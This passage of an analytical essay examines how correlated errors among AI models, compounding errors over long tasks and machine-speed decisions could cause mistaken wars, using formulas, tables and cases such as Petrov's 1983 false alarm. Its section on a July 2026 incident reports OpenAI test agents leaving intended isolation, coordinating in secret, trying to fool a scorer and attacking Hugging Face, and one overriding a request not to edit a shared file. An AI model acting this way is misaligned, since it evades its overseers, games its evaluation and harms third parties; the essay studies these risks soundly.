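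They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. But both studies mainly compare stronger models with weaker ones and don't follow the same systems as they improve.

Research from 2026 finds the same pattern in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker models. Frontier models from different developers shared errors about as much as models from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation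 of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference in shared error between related and unrelated models when 15 small models estimated quantities.

Correlations between forecast errors can overstate how far models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are good. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors even if 50 percent was the right forecast every time. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

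One possible explanation for the rising correlation is that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes this, citing earlier studies of correlated error. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent, while its rate of errors shared with other models falls from 5 to 3 percent. Shared errors then grow from a quarter of its errors to three-fifths, even though they have become rarer. A rising correlation therefore doesn't mean that capable systems fail together more often than weaker ones did.

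### Which shared mistakes prevent a settlement

As noted earlier, two sides can still settle if they share the same wrong estimate of who would win, but perhaps not if each overrates its own side. To separate the two errors, let p be A's true chance of winning, c an error that both sides make about that chance, and s the amount by which each overrates its own side. Then:

A's estimate of A's chance = p + c + s

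B's estimate of A's chance = p + c − s

The gap between the estimates is 2s, so the common error c cancels out. If war costs each side 10 of the 100 units, they can settle only if the gap is 20 points or less, which means that s can't exceed 10. With a true chance of 60 percent:

| Error | A's estimate | B's estimate | Deals that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | A gets 50 to 70 |
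| Both overrate A by 20 points | 80% | 80% | A gets 70 to 90 |
| Each overrates itself by 5 points | 65% | 55% | A gets 55 to 65 |
| Each overrates itself by 20 points | 80% | 40% | None |

In the second row, B gives up more than it should, but nobody fights.

In the studies of correlated error, every model answers the same question about the world, so the results mostly measure c. The studies don't test whether systems that advise opposing sides would each overrate their own side. The nearest evidence comes from models that judge answers. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71 percent correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate.

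If A and B use different systems, this bias could lead each side to overrate the plans its own system wrote. If they use copies of the same system, each side would also overrate the other's plans, so the bias might largely cancel out. But copies could still be overconfident in their own answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

A shared error about the cost of war can also be dangerous. If each side overrates itself by 5 points, their expectations are 10 units apart. Real costs of 10 units each add up to 20, which is more than the gap and leaves room for a deal. But if both wrongly think war would cost them only 3 units each, the total is 6, which is less than the gap, and they will fight. Jervis blamed a similar shared mistake, the expectation of a short war, for the First World War.

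### Checking one system with another

Shared errors also make it harder to catch a mistake by asking a second system. Suppose two systems each err 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. In general, if each errs with probability q and the correlation between their errors is r:

chance that both are wrong = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

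If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the probability that both are wrong is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or 3.1 percent. This is about twelve times the 0.25 percent expected if their errors were independent.

| Correlation | Both wrong | How often the second system is right when the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

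Hossain and colleagues found that three frontier models acting as judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They calculate that the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely more often than a single judge. Adding weaker models provided more independent information but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5 percent.

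Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems.

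A government that consults several AI systems before a war may take their agreement as stronger evidence than it is. A neutral arbiter that uses a similar system may repeat the error.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many related agents acted together outside a laboratory game. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could break into software through specified flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the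 rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar systems working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent quickly joined in the attack.

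The incident can't show how much of the agents' coordination came from their similarity, because it had no comparison group of unrelated agents. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. They could talk freely and mostly wanted the same thing, a way to cheat on the test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how copies working for rival governments would act. METR had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and warns that the analysis may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

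Even these agents sometimes misunderstood each other or disagreed. One accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. One changed a shared file despite a request to leave it alone. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

The agents also shared a mistake. They had worked out how to produce the secret codes they needed to pass, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have just submitted the codes. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and their search for information about it led to the attack on Hugging Face. They had all got this belief from the same published paper, so shared evidence may explain the mistake as well as shared reasoning does.

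Discussion corrected some other errors. When some agents blamed memory problems for their computers' unexplained restarts, others reported restarts without such problems, and the theory lost support. But each restart gave the agents new evidence, while the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer investigate.

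## Whether fewer errors per decision make up for faster decisions

An error does no harm if someone notices and undoes it in time. The number of harmful errors therefore depends on three things:

harmful errors per day = decisions per day × error rate × share of errors not caught in time

Suppose a human team makes 10 consequential decisions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong. A machine's error rate is a thousand times lower, but it makes 200,000 decisions a day.

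| | Errors per day | Share caught in time | Harmful errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 × 1% = 0.1 | 95% | 0.005 |
| Machine | 200,000 × 0.001% = 2 | 99.9% | 0.002 |

The machine makes 20 times as many errors as the team, but its safeguards catch so many of them that it does harm only about once every 500 days, compared with once every 200 days for the team. If the safeguards caught 95 percent of errors, as the team does, the machine would do harm every ten days. They need to catch at least 99.75 percent for the machine to do no more harm than the team. Halving the share of errors that go uncaught reduces harm as much as halving the error rate.

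Three independent checks that each catch 90 percent of errors would together catch 99.9 percent. But checks that use similar AI systems may tend to miss the same errors. If the second and third checks each missed half of the errors that reached them, 2.5 percent of errors would get through all three, and the machine would do ten times as much harm as the team.

The formula also treats every decision as equally dangerous. A machine may reach 200,000 decisions by splitting one large decision into thousands of small ones, each with little at stake. Faster decisions are most worrying when any one of them could start a conflict, for example if thousands of drones could each fire without permission.

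### Errors over many steps

Often each decision builds on the one before. If a task has n steps, each step has an error rate of e, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then:

chance that the whole task succeeds = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. If a check catches nine in ten errors before the next step, the error rate falls to 0.1 percent and the task succeeds 90 percent of the time.

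| Error rate per step | Steps possible at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 69 | about 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | about 693 | about 223 | about 10 |
| 0.01% | about 6,931 | about 2,231 | about 100 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent lets an AI complete tasks ten times longer, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship between accuracy and task length to argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is.

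They then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number. The model had to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being correct after 15 turns, because its error rate rose as the task went on.

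To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. Models made more errors at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Larger models did better with a long record, but not with one full of errors. Removing the earlier turns helped, but asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. At 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. So this source of error seems to shrink with better training, although longer reasoning introduces incoherence of its own. The test is also artificial, and its scoring gives models no credit for correcting their mistakes.

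### Time horizons at different levels of reliability

In METR's tests, a model's time horizon falls sharply when the required success rate rises.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and are based on METR's older set of tasks. The 80 percent figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam, and its 50 percent figure is at the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. In METR's November update, which uses longer tasks, recent models reportedly have time horizons of about a working week.

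These figures are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek) gives 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure. If it counts as success, the result is too high for METR to measure reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the rate of improvement.

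A tenfold increase in task length is also harder for AI systems at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

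AI agents perform worse at work than on METR's tests. Naam puts their 80 percent horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure himself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, among tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. People could not intervene as often if agents were making military decisions in seconds.

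### The half-life of an AI agent

A decision that could start a war needs much more than 80 percent reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate doesn't measure reliable performance. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, so researchers have to estimate it from a curve.

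The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). On this curve, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth.

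A constant failure rate fitted METR's early data on AI agents roughly as well as METR's own curve, but it fitted the data on people less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would complete about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different abilities.

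Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had persuaded him by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. For every model, the best fit had a falling rate. A falling rate makes success on very long tasks more likely than a constant rate implies, but it shortens the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with the shape typical of Hamilton's results gives about 50 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

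The average failure rate across many tasks can fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 50 percent chance. An agent would complete 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. Its average failure rate would fall from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third, even though the hourly rate for each task stays constant.

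In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves this point for the curves that Hamilton and METR use, and proposes a test based on repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should complete the same one-hour task twice in a row about as often as it completes a two-hour task. In the example, both happen 53 percent of the time. If the rate falls within a task, the agent should complete the two-hour task more often than it completes the one-hour task twice in a row.

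In METR's original data, five leading models showed the opposite pattern, which is evidence against a constant or falling error rate. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The test also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the pattern might arise because human completion time is only a rough measure of difficulty. It is therefore unclear whether an agent would become more or less likely to make a mistake as a long crisis went on.

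### When there is no time to notice

Faster decisions can make a harmless error harmful by leaving less time to catch it. Suppose people take 10 minutes on average to recognise a false alarm, and each minute have the same chance of recognising one they haven't yet caught. The share of false alarms they miss then falls by the same fraction each minute, as in Ord's half-life. A machine that checks 100 times faster would take six seconds on average.

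| Time before the response is irreversible | False alarms that people miss | False alarms that the machine misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | almost none |
| 10 minutes | 37% | almost none |
| 1 minute | 90% | 0.005% |
| 6 seconds | 99% | 37% |

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge the warning, since an American missile would take about half an hour to arrive. He reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

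The superiors of the man often credited with preventing a nuclear war might also have waited for the radar evidence. A capable AI system might have judged the alarm false sooner, because a first strike with only five missiles was implausible. But faster reasoning would not have produced the radar evidence sooner, because ground radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. A system that retaliated within a minute would have acted before that evidence could exist.

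Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows how quickly losses can grow when nobody understands an automated system's mistake. On 1 August 2012, the firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began running old code that nobody had removed. While handling 212 customer orders, that server made about four million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

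According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's computers sent 97 e-mails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not act on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old code too. The trading software was fast but not capable, so the case does not show that a capable system would make such a mistake. An AI monitor might have read the e-mails and stopped the trading within seconds.

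In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares accidents like these to a possible "flash war", in which two automated forces react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. No outside authority can halt a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading. *When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examines how faster weapons could also make crises less stable before any accident happens, because a side that expects to lose quickly has more reason to strike first.

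### Standing down at machine speed

People who expect capable systems to avoid mistaken wars can reply that speed helps both sides correct errors. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Two AI systems could exchange thousands of questions and answers in a minute. If A's sensors wrongly showed a launch by B, B's system could immediately offer evidence that B's missiles were still in place, which A's system could check against other sensors. If one of B's drones fired by mistake, B could explain and withdraw the others before A decided how to respond.

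In the last table, the share of false alarms missed depends only on the ratio of the time available to the time needed to check. If attacks and checks both became a hundred times faster, the share would not change. Faster systems therefore reduce the danger when they speed up checking more than irreversible action. This seems plausible for software errors, since one machine can examine another's records quickly. It is less plausible when the decisive evidence has to come from a radar or a person, or when B would have to expose its forces to prove its innocence.

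Being able to stand down quickly also doesn't mean that a system will do so, as the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises showed.

### When delay is dangerous

Two capable systems could agree to wait ten minutes before any irreversible response. But each may prefer that only the other waits. Suppose that a side without a delay has a 5 percent chance of starting an accidental war, a side with one has a 0.5 percent chance, and a war costs each side 100 units. If only one side delays, it also loses 15 units because it is exposed to surprise attack, while its rival gains 8 from being able to threaten one. A's results are:

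| | B delays | B doesn't delay |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | −1 | −20.5 |
| A doesn't delay | 2.5 | −10 |

A and B each do better without a delay, whatever the other does. Both therefore go without one and end up at −10, although both would prefer the −1 they would get if both had a delay. Neither has misjudged the other or the risk of an accident. The misperception comes later, when a false alarm starts a war that a delay would have prevented.

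If both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, a side that delayed alone might lose only 3 units and its rival might gain only 2. A would then delay whatever B did, because it would get −1 rather than −3.5 if B delayed, and −8.5 rather than −10 if B did not. Otherwise, the sides need a commitment that each can verify. Programs that delay only if the other side's program does the same could provide one, but B would also have to be sure that A had no second system without the delay.

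### Evidence from pauses

Financial markets provide some evidence that even very short pauses can work. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as automated traders reacted to each other. An exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the contract's price stabilised and then began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, many of which kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes.

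China had a worse experience with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. A planned pause in a military crisis could likewise encourage a side to attack before the pause began.

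Governments have agreed to slow down nuclear decisions, but they cannot verify most of these agreements. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other. Either could restore the targets within minutes, and neither could verify that the other had removed them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, again without a way to verify it. Horowitz and Scharre proposed further measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

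A physical delay is harder to cheat on than a delay in software. China is thought to have stored most of its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles for decades, so that no computer error could launch those warheads immediately. A rival might also see preparations to mount the warheads. But in a crisis, the rival could take those preparations for the start of an attack, and each side might hurry to ready its own missiles first.
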